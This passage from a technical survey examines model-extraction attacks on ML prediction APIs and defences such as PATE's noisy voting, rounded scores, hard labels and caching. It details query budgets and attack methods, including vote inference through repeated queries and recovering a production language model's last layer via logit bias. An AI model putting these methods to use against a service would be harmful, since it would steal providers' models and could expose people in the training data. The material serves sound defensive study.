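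When σ is large, the number of labels needed grows as about π(σ/margin)², so doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries the extractor needs. In Papernot and colleagues' worst-case privacy analysis, doubling the noise also cuts the privacy loss from each answer to a quarter. A provider that sets its query limit by that analysis can then answer four times as many queries under the same guarantee, which matches the increase the extractor needs. Adding noise without tightening the query limit would therefore achieve very little against a patient extractor.

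Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, tested this kind of noise on linear classifiers. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its weights determine the boundary's direction. Their extractor used active learning, generating each new query based on earlier answers. It needed 900 queries to recover almost exactly the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 input features. When the service reversed each label with 40% probability, a noise-tolerant algorithm needed 36,546 queries.

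This is about a 40-fold increase, compared with 25-fold from the formula. At the price Amazon then charged, the cost of the attack rose from 9 cents to $3.65, while a paying customer would have received wrong answers to two in five questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that changing answers at a constant rate is not an effective defence. They add that with many classes, the right answer can still be the most common one even when more than half of the answers are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly.

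The same imbalance appears with neural networks. He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!*, trained BERT classifiers on news articles, blog posts and customer reviews. The extractor sent each classifier text from a different source, using as many queries as the classifier had training examples, and trained a copy on the returned scores. As a defence, the service added Gaussian noise to those scores. The table gives the task accuracies without noise and at the highest noise level.

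| Text | Deployed model, no noise | Deployed model, with noise | Copy, no noise | Copy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 79.99% | 65.13% | 71.95% | 69.05% |
| Blog posts | 97.07% | 62.23% | 88.16% | 81.77% |
| Reviews | 85.53% | 63.21% | 85.33% | 83.88% |

The noise lowered the deployed model's accuracy by 15 to 35 points and the copy's by 1 to 6. In all three cases the copy was more accurate than the deployed model, by about 20 points for blog posts and reviews. Lower noise levels had little effect on either model's accuracy.

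Here the extractor received a full set of noisy scores, which carry more information than PATE's single label, so a copy of a PATE ensemble would probably lose more accuracy than these copies did. The effect on customers is easier to compare, because someone who wants only the top class gets the highest of several noisy scores, much as in PATE's noisy max.

Errors that the provider chooses deliberately affect learning differently from random ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can learn to any desired accuracy from randomly reversed labels, as long as the error rate stays clear of one half. But if an adversary decides which examples to corrupt and how, the learner's own error cannot fall below a level set by the error rate, however much data it has.

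In one of the defences that He and colleagues tested, the service gave just over half of the probability to the most likely class, just under half to the least likely, and zero to the others. Customers still got the correct top class, but the accuracy of the copies fell to between 39% and 48%. An extractor who noticed the pattern could discard the scores and keep only the top class as a hard label. Copies trained on hard labels in the same study were between 69% and 86% accurate. PATE returns only a hard label, and it doesn't choose its noise according to which errors would most mislead a copy.

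### Contested inputs and fidelity

The multiplier 1/(1 − 2η)² also works for one kind of input at a time. At σ = 40, an extractor needs almost no extra labels for inputs with a margin of 200 votes. For the MNIST digit on which the teachers split 117 to 99, the flip rate between the two leading classes is 37.5%, so the extractor needs about 16 times as many labels to learn the right answer for similar inputs. With a margin of two votes, it needs about 1,250 times as many.

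The noise therefore protects only a narrow band of inputs around the decision boundary. As with refusals, a copy that gets these inputs wrong loses little task accuracy. It also loses little fidelity on average, but someone trying to get a spam message just past a filter needs accuracy most on these inputs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a defence whose noise has this pattern. The service keeps a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one to answer each query. Nearly all of these classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, but the answers close to it are little better than chance.

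The best active-learning attacks failed against this defence because they concentrate their queries near the boundary. A cruder attack succeeded by sending random inputs, multiplying each one by its label (+1 or −1) and averaging the results. Each answer moves the average slightly towards the direction of the true weights, while the errors tend to cancel out. The attack needed up to 10,000 queries to reduce the distance between the copy's weights and the original's to 0.1, and about 10 million to reduce it to 0.001.

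If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a distance of 0.1 means the two classifiers disagree on about 3% of inputs, and a distance of 0.001 means about 0.03%. So the extractor can reach about 97% fidelity with fairly few queries, but gaining most of the remaining 3% takes around a thousand times as many. These figures are for linear models, and no comparable theorem covers neural networks, but a PATE ensemble would probably show a similar pattern. PATE is easier to copy in one respect, because some answers in the tested defence were wrong more than half the time, which doesn't happen in a two-class PATE vote.

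Active learning can still help an extractor at the start. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues had the teachers first label the inputs the student was least sure about. For the same number of queries, this raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points over labelling arbitrary inputs. Early in training, a copy is unsure about many inputs that the teachers agree on, so their labels are reliable. Later, the inputs it is still unsure about are more likely to divide the teachers too, so the extractor may do better to go back to ordinary inputs.

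The noise could hinder extractors more if they have no realistic inputs. Krishna and colleagues trained five BERT models on the same question-answering data, changing only the random starting point, and measured how far their answers overlapped on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 90 on real questions, 53 on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, and 41 when the passages were random words too. PATE's teachers learn from separate data and would probably agree even less. Nonsense queries would therefore produce narrower voting margins, more wrong labels and more refusals.

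Without any noise, nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages produced a copy that scored 86 on real questions, against 91 for the original. Krishna and colleagues also found that the queries on which the five models agreed most trained better copies than the same number of random queries. Confident-GNMax would roughly make this selection for the extractor, since it tends to refuse queries on which the teachers disagree. The extractor would have to send more queries to collect the same number of answers, but those answers would be more useful.

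## Rounded scores and label-only answers

Besides adding noise, PATE returns only the winning class instead of a score for every class. This is a form of quantisation, which makes answers coarser. A provider can quantise answers without adding noise, and customers still get the class the model chose. Experiments with rounded scores and hard labels therefore show how much of PATE's resistance to copying would come from coarse answers alone.

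### Rounding and withholding scores

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Each set of scores again gives the extractor equations in the unknown parameters, and rounding makes those equations slightly wrong. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML already reported only five decimals. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but the copies still matched the original far better than copies made from labels alone.

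Rounding did more to protect some decision trees. The attack on trees distinguishes branches by their confidence scores, which rounding can make identical. For two of the classification trees, the attack worked as well as before until the scores were rounded to two decimals. For the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined it.

The researchers then withheld the scores altogether. The table gives the average number of queries per model with and without the scores. The neural networks had one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

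| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with hard labels only | Fidelity of the label-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% |

With scores, the copies of the two regression models were essentially perfect, and those of the neural networks had a fidelity above 99.9%. Hard labels made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive. For softmax regression, the extractor needed about 100 queries per parameter. At Amazon's price at the time, the average cost of copying such a model rose from about 3 cents to $2.60, and copying a neural network cost about $11. Tramèr and colleagues thought this might still be worthwhile for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector. For neural networks, they doubted that paying for still more queries would save an extractor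 money compared with using the service.

### How much information a label carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A hard label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or 3.32 bits for ten classes. Ten scores that add up to 1, each rounded to two decimals, have about four trillion possible combinations, so they can carry up to 42 bits. This difference helps explain why the attack on rounded scores consistently did so much better than the attacks on hard labels.

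Noise lowers the ceiling further. Suppose a label is wrong with probability η and the errors fall evenly on the other classes. Then

bits per label ≤ log₂ K − H(η) − η log₂(K − 1)

where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η). H(η) measures the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong, and the last term measures the uncertainty about which class is right if it is. With ten classes, an error rate of 10% leaves at most 2.54 bits per label, and an error rate of 40% leaves 1.08. With two classes, an error rate of 40% leaves only 0.03 bits.

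An API that gives out very little information can still reveal enough to train a good model. PATE's 2018 MNIST student reached 98.5% accuracy with 286 hard labels, which carried at most 950 bits in total, enough to store about 30 network parameters as 32-bit numbers.

The student could manage with so few bits because it also had unlabelled images. If an extractor's own images of digits already fall into ten groups, one for each digit, it only has to find out which digit each group shows. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match ten groups to ten digits, so this takes log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits. Nine hard labels are enough, one for an image from each of nine groups, because the tenth digit follows by elimination. If 98% of the images are in the right group, the copy is 98% accurate after nine queries. With noise, the extractor would have to ask about several images from each group and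 take the most common answer, but it would still need few queries.

Jagielski and colleagues found the same effect with real images. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using the API's answers for only 250 images. A copy trained on those images alone reached 53.35% accuracy, while a copy also trained on the rest of the image collection, without labels, reached 87.98% with no more queries. The API returned scores, so the result is better evidence about the value of unlabelled data than about hard labels.

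The ceiling on bits therefore limits what an extractor can learn from the deployed model, but the copy's accuracy also depends on what the extractor already has. The limit matters more for information available nowhere else, such as the model's exact parameters. Storing 100,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits. If the parameters could have any values, an extractor would need at least 960,000 ten-class labels to learn them all.

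### Exact parameters and working copies

Some attackers try to recover the parameters themselves, or an equivalent set that gives the same answer to every input. Jagielski and colleagues did this for small networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. As the network's input changes, its scores therefore follow straight lines with occasional bends, and each bend reveals something about one neuron's weights. They attacked MNIST classifiers with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, using 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.98% of test images.

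This attack needs the model's raw scores at 64-bit precision, because the attacker measures a bend by comparing scores that are almost equal. Jagielski and colleagues note that the attack fails if the provider perturbs the scores, leaves out the scores for some classes or returns only a label.

Distillation is much less sensitive to such measures. In another experiment, the same researchers copied an image classifier with 1,000 classes and let the extractor see only the five highest scores. After about 130,000 queries, the right class was among the copy's top five guesses 82.97% of the time. The figure was 82.71% for a copy trained on all 1,000 scores.

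Krishna and colleagues removed all the scores from the output of three BERT-based text classifiers, then trained copies on the answers to queries made from Wikipedia text.

| Task | Deployed model | Copy from scores | Copy from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Is the answer to a question yes or no? | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

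Hiding the scores reduced the copies' performance by less than one percentage point on each task. Like the deployed models, the copies started from the public version of BERT, which already encoded much of the linguistic knowledge the tasks required. Krishna and colleagues conclude that hiding the scores is not a viable defence. *DivQAT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, likewise describes truncated scores as ineffective against the best attackers.

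However, distillation rarely produces an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues found that even an extractor with the original training images could not get much above 93.4% fidelity on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, because random choices during training lead to different models. Fidelity was about 67% on images altered to fool the original. An exact copy is more useful for finding such images. Every one that the researchers built using exact copies of MNIST classifiers also fooled the originals. Quantisation is therefore a better defence against an attacker who needs an exact copy than against one who wants a free substitute for the service.

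Cryptographers have shown that exact extraction is possible even from hard labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first such attack, which took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. The attack's running time grows exponentially, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) followed with a method meant to avoid this growth.

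*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the improvement does not hold for every network. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack unless the attacker recovers its parameters. Inputs that switch the neuron off become exponentially harder to find as the network gets deeper, so the paper proposes recovering the neuron's parameters from later layers instead.

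Extraction still takes a very large number of queries. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They needed about 21 million queries for the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. For the third, they used 4.9 billion and recovered the weights of 26 of the 64 neurons, without their signs.

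They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s, with about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that could see the raw scores needed about 164 million, so hiding the scores raised the number roughly 13-fold. At Amazon's 2016 prices, 2.1 billion queries would cost about $209,000, far more than training such a network.

PATE's noise would probably stop these attacks in their present form, because they depend on locating points on the decision boundary very precisely. At such points, the two leading classes have nearly equal vote counts, so the noisy label is nearly random between the two. The attacks also assume that the target is a single ReLU network, while PATE's answer comes from a vote among many models.

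### Why providers restricted token probabilities

Commercial language models are a practical example of exact extraction. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary can contain around 100,000 tokens, but the model's last layer calculates all their scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension.

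*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on the hidden dimension being smaller than the vocabulary. If the hidden dimension is 2,048, the full lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects slightly more than 2,048 lists can therefore work out the hidden dimension and reconstruct the last layer up to a linear transformation.

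The APIs did not return full lists of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (a setting called logit bias). The researchers used these two features to reconstruct the missing scores. They extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They also found the hidden dimension of a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000.

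Withholding the probabilities would not have prevented this. An attacker who saw only the chosen token could still learn about the scores by measuring how large a bias was needed to change the choice. This method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returned probabilities. A hard label hides less when customers can adjust the scores behind it, which PATE's ensemble does not allow because a customer supplies only the input.

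Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers considered adding noise to the scores, among other defences. Enough noise would prevent the attack but could make the model less useful. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that token probabilities were once widely available and that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

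This restriction helps to protect the parameters but does much less against distillation. Libon and colleagues explain that people usually distil a language model by training another model on its written responses, which does not require token probabilities. The attack on the last layer recovered only a small part of each model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to further layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does.

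### Quantised scores as a defence

Some customers need more than a label. A low top score, for instance, can warn them that an input is unlike anything the model was trained on. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that returns scores but makes them coarse enough to hinder an extractor.

In the stronger of its two versions, ModelGuard-S, the provider keeps a list of earlier score sets for each winning class. For each query, the provider computes the true scores and returns the first set in the winning class's list that is close enough to them. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. The winning class never changes, but many inputs receive identical scores, so the extractor cannot tell exactly what the true scores were.

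The provider sets a limit, ε, on the total change in the scores across all classes. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The largest possible change is 2, and the main experiments used a limit of 1. Choosing the first suitable set instead of the closest means the same input always gets the same answer. If the closest were chosen, an answer might change as the list grew, which would tell the extractor more about the true scores.

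Tang and colleagues compared this method with rounding the scores to one decimal place and with returning only the class. They tried several attacks on each defence, including some designed to reconstruct the original scores. In the most successful attacks, the extractor sent 50,000 photographs from a general image collection. The table shows the accuracy of the best copy.

| Dataset | Classes | Deployed model | Copy, full scores | Copy, one decimal | Copy, hard labels | Copy, ModelGuard-S |
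|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 81.76% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 66.33% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 64.83% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 87.37% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

Hard labels reduced the copies' accuracy by between 2 and 18 percentage points. The loss was largest for the bird species, probably because most of the extractor's photographs did not show birds. If the classifier has to assign a bird species to a photograph of a truck, the extractor learns very little from the label alone, but can still learn something from a full set of scores about how the model responds to shapes and colours. Fidelity also fell more for the birds, from 79.67% to 57.59%, than for CIFAR-10, where it fell from 89.72% to 88.12%.

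The ten-class result is the most relevant to PATE, whose MNIST and SVHN experiments also had ten classes. Tang and colleagues conclude that with so few classes, no defence that preserves the winning class can offer much protection, because an extractor can easily copy the model from hard labels.

The extractor could also recover some of the lost detail by sending several slightly altered versions of each image and averaging the labels. If most versions are labelled "fox" and a few "dog", the average is a rough soft label. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of the label-only copy from 55.54% to 61.19%, closing more than half of the gap to the 65.96% reached with full scores.

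Hard labels were a bigger obstacle when the extractor had few real images. In a second set of attacks, it started with 1,000 photographs and generated further queries from them. The best copy of the CIFAR-100 model reached 40.52% accuracy with full scores but 23.22% with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 75.50% to 63.28%. Cheng and colleagues' defended ensemble was an exception because most of its protection came from the scores.

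ModelGuard-S protected the models about as well as hard labels did, while giving customers more information. Tang and colleagues measured that information by testing how well the highest score in each answer picked out images unlike the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ModelGuard-S had a rating of at least 0.8 when the limit on changes was 0.75 or below, and above 0.7 in most cases with limits up to 1.5. Hard labels had a rating of 0.5, because every answer looked equally confident.

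Customers who need only the class lose no accuracy when the API returns a hard label, but PATE's noise makes those labels less accurate. PATE would therefore have to add substantial protection of its own to be worthwhile against extraction. Tang and colleagues left random perturbations out of their analysis because an extractor can send the same query many times and average the answers.

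## What repeated queries recover from the noise

When a service returns hard labels without noise, an extractor that sends the same input twice gets the same class twice and learns nothing from the second answer. PATE draws new noise for every query, so if the teachers disagree, the answers vary, and how often each class comes back depends on how many votes it received. An extractor can therefore repeat a query and use the frequencies to estimate the vote histogram, which is a form of soft label. The noise can thus undo some of the protection PATE gets from returning only the winning class.

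### Turning frequencies back into votes

Take the MNIST digit for which 117 teachers voted for 2 and 99 for 3, and suppose these were the only two classes. With σ = 40 and a margin of 18 votes, the earlier formula for a rival overtaking the leader gives

P(runner-up wins) = Φ(−18 / (40√2)) ≈ 37.5%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. An extractor that sends the digit 1,000 times will get the answer "3" about 375 times. If it knows σ, which PATE's developers treat as public, it can run the calculation in reverse:

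margin = −σ√2 · Φ⁻¹(0.375) ≈ 18 votes

If it also knows that there were 216 votes in total, it can work out both counts.

With 1,000 repeats, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. At this margin, each point corresponds to about 1.5 votes, so the standard error of the margin is about 2.3 votes. It would be about 7 votes with 100 repeats and 0.7 with 10,000. Without noise, the extractor would learn only that 2 had won, even after 10,000 repeats.

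Lopsided votes are harder to recover because the runner-up seldom wins. The table shows what 10,000 repeats would reveal about a two-class vote of 225 to 25, a margin of 200.

| Noise scale σ | Expected wins for the runner-up | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | about 10 votes |
| 60 | 92 | 3.3 votes |
| 100 | 786 | 2.6 votes |
| 400 | 3,618 | 7.3 votes |

At σ = 40, the estimate depends on the couple of answers in which the runner-up wins, and in about one run in eight it would never win. Adding noise makes the runner-up win often enough to measure, but too much noise obscures the differences between vote counts and makes the estimate worse again.

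Refusals can reveal the votes too, because the refusal rate under Confident-GNMax depends on the leading label's vote count. At the 2018 settings for MNIST, repeating a query 1,000 times would reveal that count to within about 6 votes, even if the teachers were unanimous and the returned label almost never changed.

### The experiment on vote histograms

With more than two classes, the frequency of each answer depends on all the counts at once. Wang and colleagues derived the formula for it. If n_k teachers vote for class k, then

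P(answer = k) = ∫ (1/σ) φ((t − n_k)/σ) · ∏ Φ((t − n_i)/σ) dt

where φ is the standard normal density and the product runs over every class except k. For each value t that the noisy count of class k might take, the formula multiplies the likelihood of that value by the chance that every other noisy count is lower.

The attack sends one input many times and records how often each label is returned. It then starts from a trial histogram of teacher votes, computes the label frequencies it would produce, and adjusts the counts until the two sets of frequencies match. Adding the same number to every count would not change the frequencies, so the last step shifts all the counts equally until they add up to the number of teachers.

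Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation on their thirty MNIST and SVHN histograms, each with 250 votes. They first set σ to 40 and stopped when the queries had used up the privacy budget from the 2018 PATE experiments, which was ε = 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the attack miscounted 11% of the votes for MNIST and 5% for SVHN.

A baseline for these figures is to guess, from the winning class alone, that the vote was unanimous. For the same histograms, that guess would miscount about 28% of the votes for MNIST and 11% for SVHN. The attack therefore removed more than half of that error, but it didn't recover the histograms exactly.

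The researchers then allowed 10,000 queries per input and varied σ from 40 to 100. The error fell as the noise increased and was often as low as 3%, or between seven and eight votes. The privacy loss of these runs ranged from about 1 to 12, so some would have exceeded both earlier budgets.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the noise by "eclipsing", in which one class wins nearly always and the others come up too rarely for the attacker to estimate their frequencies. More noise lets those other classes win more often, which can outweigh the extra randomness in each answer. In a further test on one SVHN histogram, the error was highest with almost no noise, fell as σ rose, and increased again at σ = 400. The two-class table above shows the same pattern.

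More noise also lowers the privacy loss from each answer, so a provider that tracks only this loss may allow more repeats, even though each repeat reveals more about the votes. The 2025 survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* still lists vote inference among PATE's weaknesses and calls for stronger noise mechanisms. These experiments suggest that a moderate increase in σ could make vote inference easier.

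### Repeating a query or sending a new one

Wang and colleagues were concerned that votes can expose the person whose details are in the query. Their ensemble predicted income from census records without the education columns, and disagreement among the teachers helped to identify people with PhDs. They did not train a copy on the histograms they recovered, so any benefit to extraction is an inference from other research on soft labels. This inference is reasonable, since full scores produced a much better copy than hard labels in Tang and colleagues' bird experiment.

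But each repeat uses a query that could have gone to a new input. By Papernot and colleagues' worst-case formula, a budget of ε = 1.97 covers only about 120 answers at σ = 40. The budget covers more answers when the teachers agree, but they disagree on the contested digit. An extractor could use the whole budget on that one image and still estimate the vote margin with an error of six or seven votes. The same budget was enough to train PATE's MNIST student on 286 answers to different images.

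By Angluin and Laird's formula, an extractor also needs fewer queries if it sends a new input each time than if it repeats inputs. At a flip rate of 37.5%, sending new inputs takes about 16 times as many queries as learning without noise. Sending each input 41 times and keeping the most common answer, which would be right about 95% of the time, takes about 50 times as many. New inputs also train the copy on more of the input space.

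Li (2024) reports a related result in *Recovering Utility in LDP Schemes by Training with Noiseˆ2*, which studies customers who add noise to their inputs before sending them to a cloud service. The noise hides the customer's data but makes the service's labels less accurate. Li trained a local model on the labels of many such inputs and used it to recover the correct labels.

Repeating a query makes more sense when realistic inputs are scarce, as they might be for a rare type of medical scan. It also suits an attacker who cares about one input. A spammer could use the margin to tell whether rewording a message had brought it closer to passing the filter, even if the most common answer was still "spam".

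Researchers have used repeated queries to copy protected models, though not models protected by PATE. The defence they attacked, from *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019), randomly reverses some labels close to the decision boundary. In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) sent each query many times, averaged the answers and solved for the parameters of logistic regression models. With 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 61% to 67% of inputs, depending on the dataset. With 20,000 queries, agreement reached 88% on all three datasets.

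Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, extended the attack to small neural networks. The defence worked well at first, but its effect wore off as the number of repeated queries grew. They note that the attack becomes resource-intensive for models with very many input dimensions, such as image classifiers. These experiments show that an extractor can build a copy from averaged answers, but they are weaker evidence that repetition is the best use of its queries, because the copy's agreement with the original would probably have risen with more new inputs too.

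### Giving the same answer every time

The obvious remedy is to store each answer and return it whenever the same input arrives again. Zheng and colleagues included this in their original design so that an attacker could not collect several noisy answers to one query. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that the repeated-query attack defeats their defence without this cache. With a cache, the provider does not have to block duplicate queries, which Li and colleagues consider impractical.

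The cache has to cover all customers, because otherwise an extractor with 100 accounts could collect 100 separate answers. Caching also prevents honest customers from correcting a wrong answer by asking again. For the digit with the 117–99 split, the service would have about a 40% chance of storing the wrong label and returning it to everyone from then on.

A provider can get the same result without storing anything by deriving the noise from the input. It passes the input and a secret key through a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and uses that output to generate the noise. The same input then always gets the same noise and, as long as the teachers don't change, the same label. This is convenient for a service that runs on many servers, because they need to share only the key.

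Both methods work only on exact repeats. If the extractor changes one pixel imperceptibly, the image counts as a new input and gets new noise, but the teachers' votes will usually stay almost the same. A thousand slightly different versions could therefore reveal nearly as much as a thousand exact repeats would without either method. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to caching, and add that a cache cannot be used in systems that hide customers' queries from the provider.

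The provider could go further and look for groups of similar queries. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries that fall within a small distance of one another. An attacker might respond with inputs that look quite different but that the models treat as alike. Wang and colleagues did not test any of these defences or the attacks on them.

Even a perfect cache would not stop an extractor from averaging the labels of altered copies of an image, as Tang and colleagues' extractor did. This works even without noise, because some of the copies fall on the other side of the decision boundary from the original.

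### Fixed noise and the privacy guarantee

Storing an answer saves privacy budget when the same query is repeated. Returning the stored answer is post-processing, so a thousand identical queries use no more of the budget than one. This also benefits ordinary customers, because popular queries no longer drain the budget.

Noise derived from the input results in the same privacy loss as long as nobody can distinguish the pseudorandom function's output from true randomness. The guarantee then depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who had it could compute the noise for any input. The provider also has to change the key when it retrains the teachers. Otherwise, the noise for a given image would stay the same, and a change in its label could come only from the votes.

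The guarantee can fail if the provider tries to counter near-duplicate queries by giving similar inputs the same noise. Suppose the teachers vote 117 to 99 on each of two almost identical images, again with only two classes. With the same noise, the images always get the same label. If changing one training record makes one teacher switch sides on the second image, its margin falls from 18 to 16. The labels will then differ whenever the noise adds between 16 and 18 more votes to the runner-up than to the leader, which happens about 1.3% of the time at σ = 40.

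An outcome that is impossible with one dataset has a 1.3% chance with its neighbour. This satisfies differential privacy only if δ is at least that large, but the MNIST experiments set δ at 10⁻⁵. The usual way of adding up privacy losses does not apply here, because it requires independent noise in each new answer. It is safer for the provider to reuse the first image's stored answer for the second. The teachers then never vote on the second image, so the answer reveals nothing more about the training data. However, a customer whose image belongs to a different class may get the wrong label.

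### What repeated queries reveal about training records

Repetition also makes it easier to learn about the training data, which is what PATE's guarantee limits. *Auditing Private Prediction* measured this by testing how well an attacker could tell from an ensemble's answers which of two training sets, differing in one record, the provider had used. The paper used 250 teachers and σ = 40 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 200 teachers and σ = 25 for CIFAR-10. It calculated the leakage over 1,000 queries in each case.

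Each answer reveals so little that the researchers needed about 100 million trials per query. They could not train a new ensemble for each trial, so they estimated how the teachers' votes vary and simulated the rest. An attacker who sent the same query every time learned much more about the record than one who sent ordinary test images. The ordinary images revealed a negligible amount, even when the researchers had deliberately mislabelled the record.

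The researchers give two reasons for the difference. The teachers agree on many ordinary images, so one changed vote hardly affects the answer. A single record also cannot easily change a teacher's vote on many different images, whereas an attacker who has found one image where it does can keep sending that image. They recommend caching to limit this leakage. More recently, Zhu and colleagues used PAC privacy to bound an attacker's success over up to a million queries, including queries chosen in response to earlier answers. Their bound also concerns the training set and does not limit how well someone can copy the predictions.

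Caching therefore protects the people in the training data more than it protects the model's owner. It blocks the exact repeats that, in the audit, revealed most about individual records, but an extractor can still send many different, ordinary inputs. The audit's researchers point out that, with a reasonably small privacy budget, only natural queries like these can train a good student. The same is probably true of training an extractor's copy.

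## What the privacy accounting bounds and what it leaves open

PATE's mathematical proof covers leaks of training records but not theft of the model, because its adjacency rule compares training sets that differ in one record rather than different models.

### What PATE proves

Changing one training record affects only one of the 250 teachers. As Papernot and colleagues point out, that teacher can at most move its vote from one class to another, which changes two vote counts by one each. By PATE's theorem, the noisy answers then have nearly the same distribution as before the change.

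For the digit with the 117–99 split, again with only two classes and σ = 40, the runner-up wins 37.5% of the time. If one teacher switches from the leader to the runner-up, this rises to 38.9%. Someone who sees the runner-up win therefore learns almost nothing about whether the teacher switched.

The proof covers any change to one teacher's data, not just to a single record, because each teacher has only one vote. The provider could replace all 240 images behind one MNIST teacher and the same bound would hold. But those images are only one 250th of the data, so the ensembles trained before and after the replacement are practically the same model. PATE limits how well an observer can tell them apart, but an extractor doesn't need to, since a copy of either would serve equally well.

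### What a bound on theft would have to say

A guarantee against theft would have to compare the copy with the deployed model. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, propose a measure of this kind, which they call the privacy level of a defence:

privacy level after n queries = min over attacks, max over models f, of E[loss(f, C)]

Here C is the copy, and an attack is a method for choosing queries and learning from the answers. If the loss is the share of inputs on which the copy and the deployed model disagree, it equals one minus fidelity. Suppose a provider proved a level of 0.2 for 10,000 queries. Then, for any attack with that many queries, the copy's expected fidelity would be at most 80% for at least one model in the class under study.

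Even that would not guarantee that the provider's own model was among the hard ones to copy. But the measure does include how many queries the extractor makes and how good the copy is, which a provider would want to know. PATE's guarantee includes neither fidelity nor task accuracy. It includes the number of queries only because each answer adds to the privacy loss for the training records.

Wang, Yang and Ding also measure how much a defence degrades the answers honest customers get, as the average difference between those answers and the model's true answers. They compare defences only when this difference is the same, because a service that returned pure noise would be impossible to copy but useless.

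By their standard, independent noise is a weak defence. An extractor needs d noise-free answers to recover a linear function of d inputs. With independent noise, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to one over the squared error the extractor will accept, so it can make the copy as accurate as it likes by sending more queries. These results concern numerical outputs rather than class labels, but PATE's noise is also independent from one query to the next.

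### A private model that anyone can copy

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 with a simple example that differential privacy does not imply resistance to extraction. In their example, a learning algorithm for logistic regression discards its training data and sets every weight to zero. Its output is the same for all datasets, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. The resulting model returns a probability of 0.5 for every input, and an extractor can recover its parameters by solving equations, as with any other logistic regression.

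The privacy loss can be zero even when the model is worth stealing. Suppose that all 250 teachers in a PATE ensemble ignore their private data and use the same excellent classifier, trained on public images. No private record can change any vote, so the privacy loss is zero even if the provider adds no noise. Without noise, the extractor receives the classifier's exact labels.

Resistance to extraction also doesn't guarantee privacy. A service could answer every query at random except one, which it answered with a particular patient's diagnosis. An extractor would learn almost nothing about the underlying model, but the patient would have no privacy.

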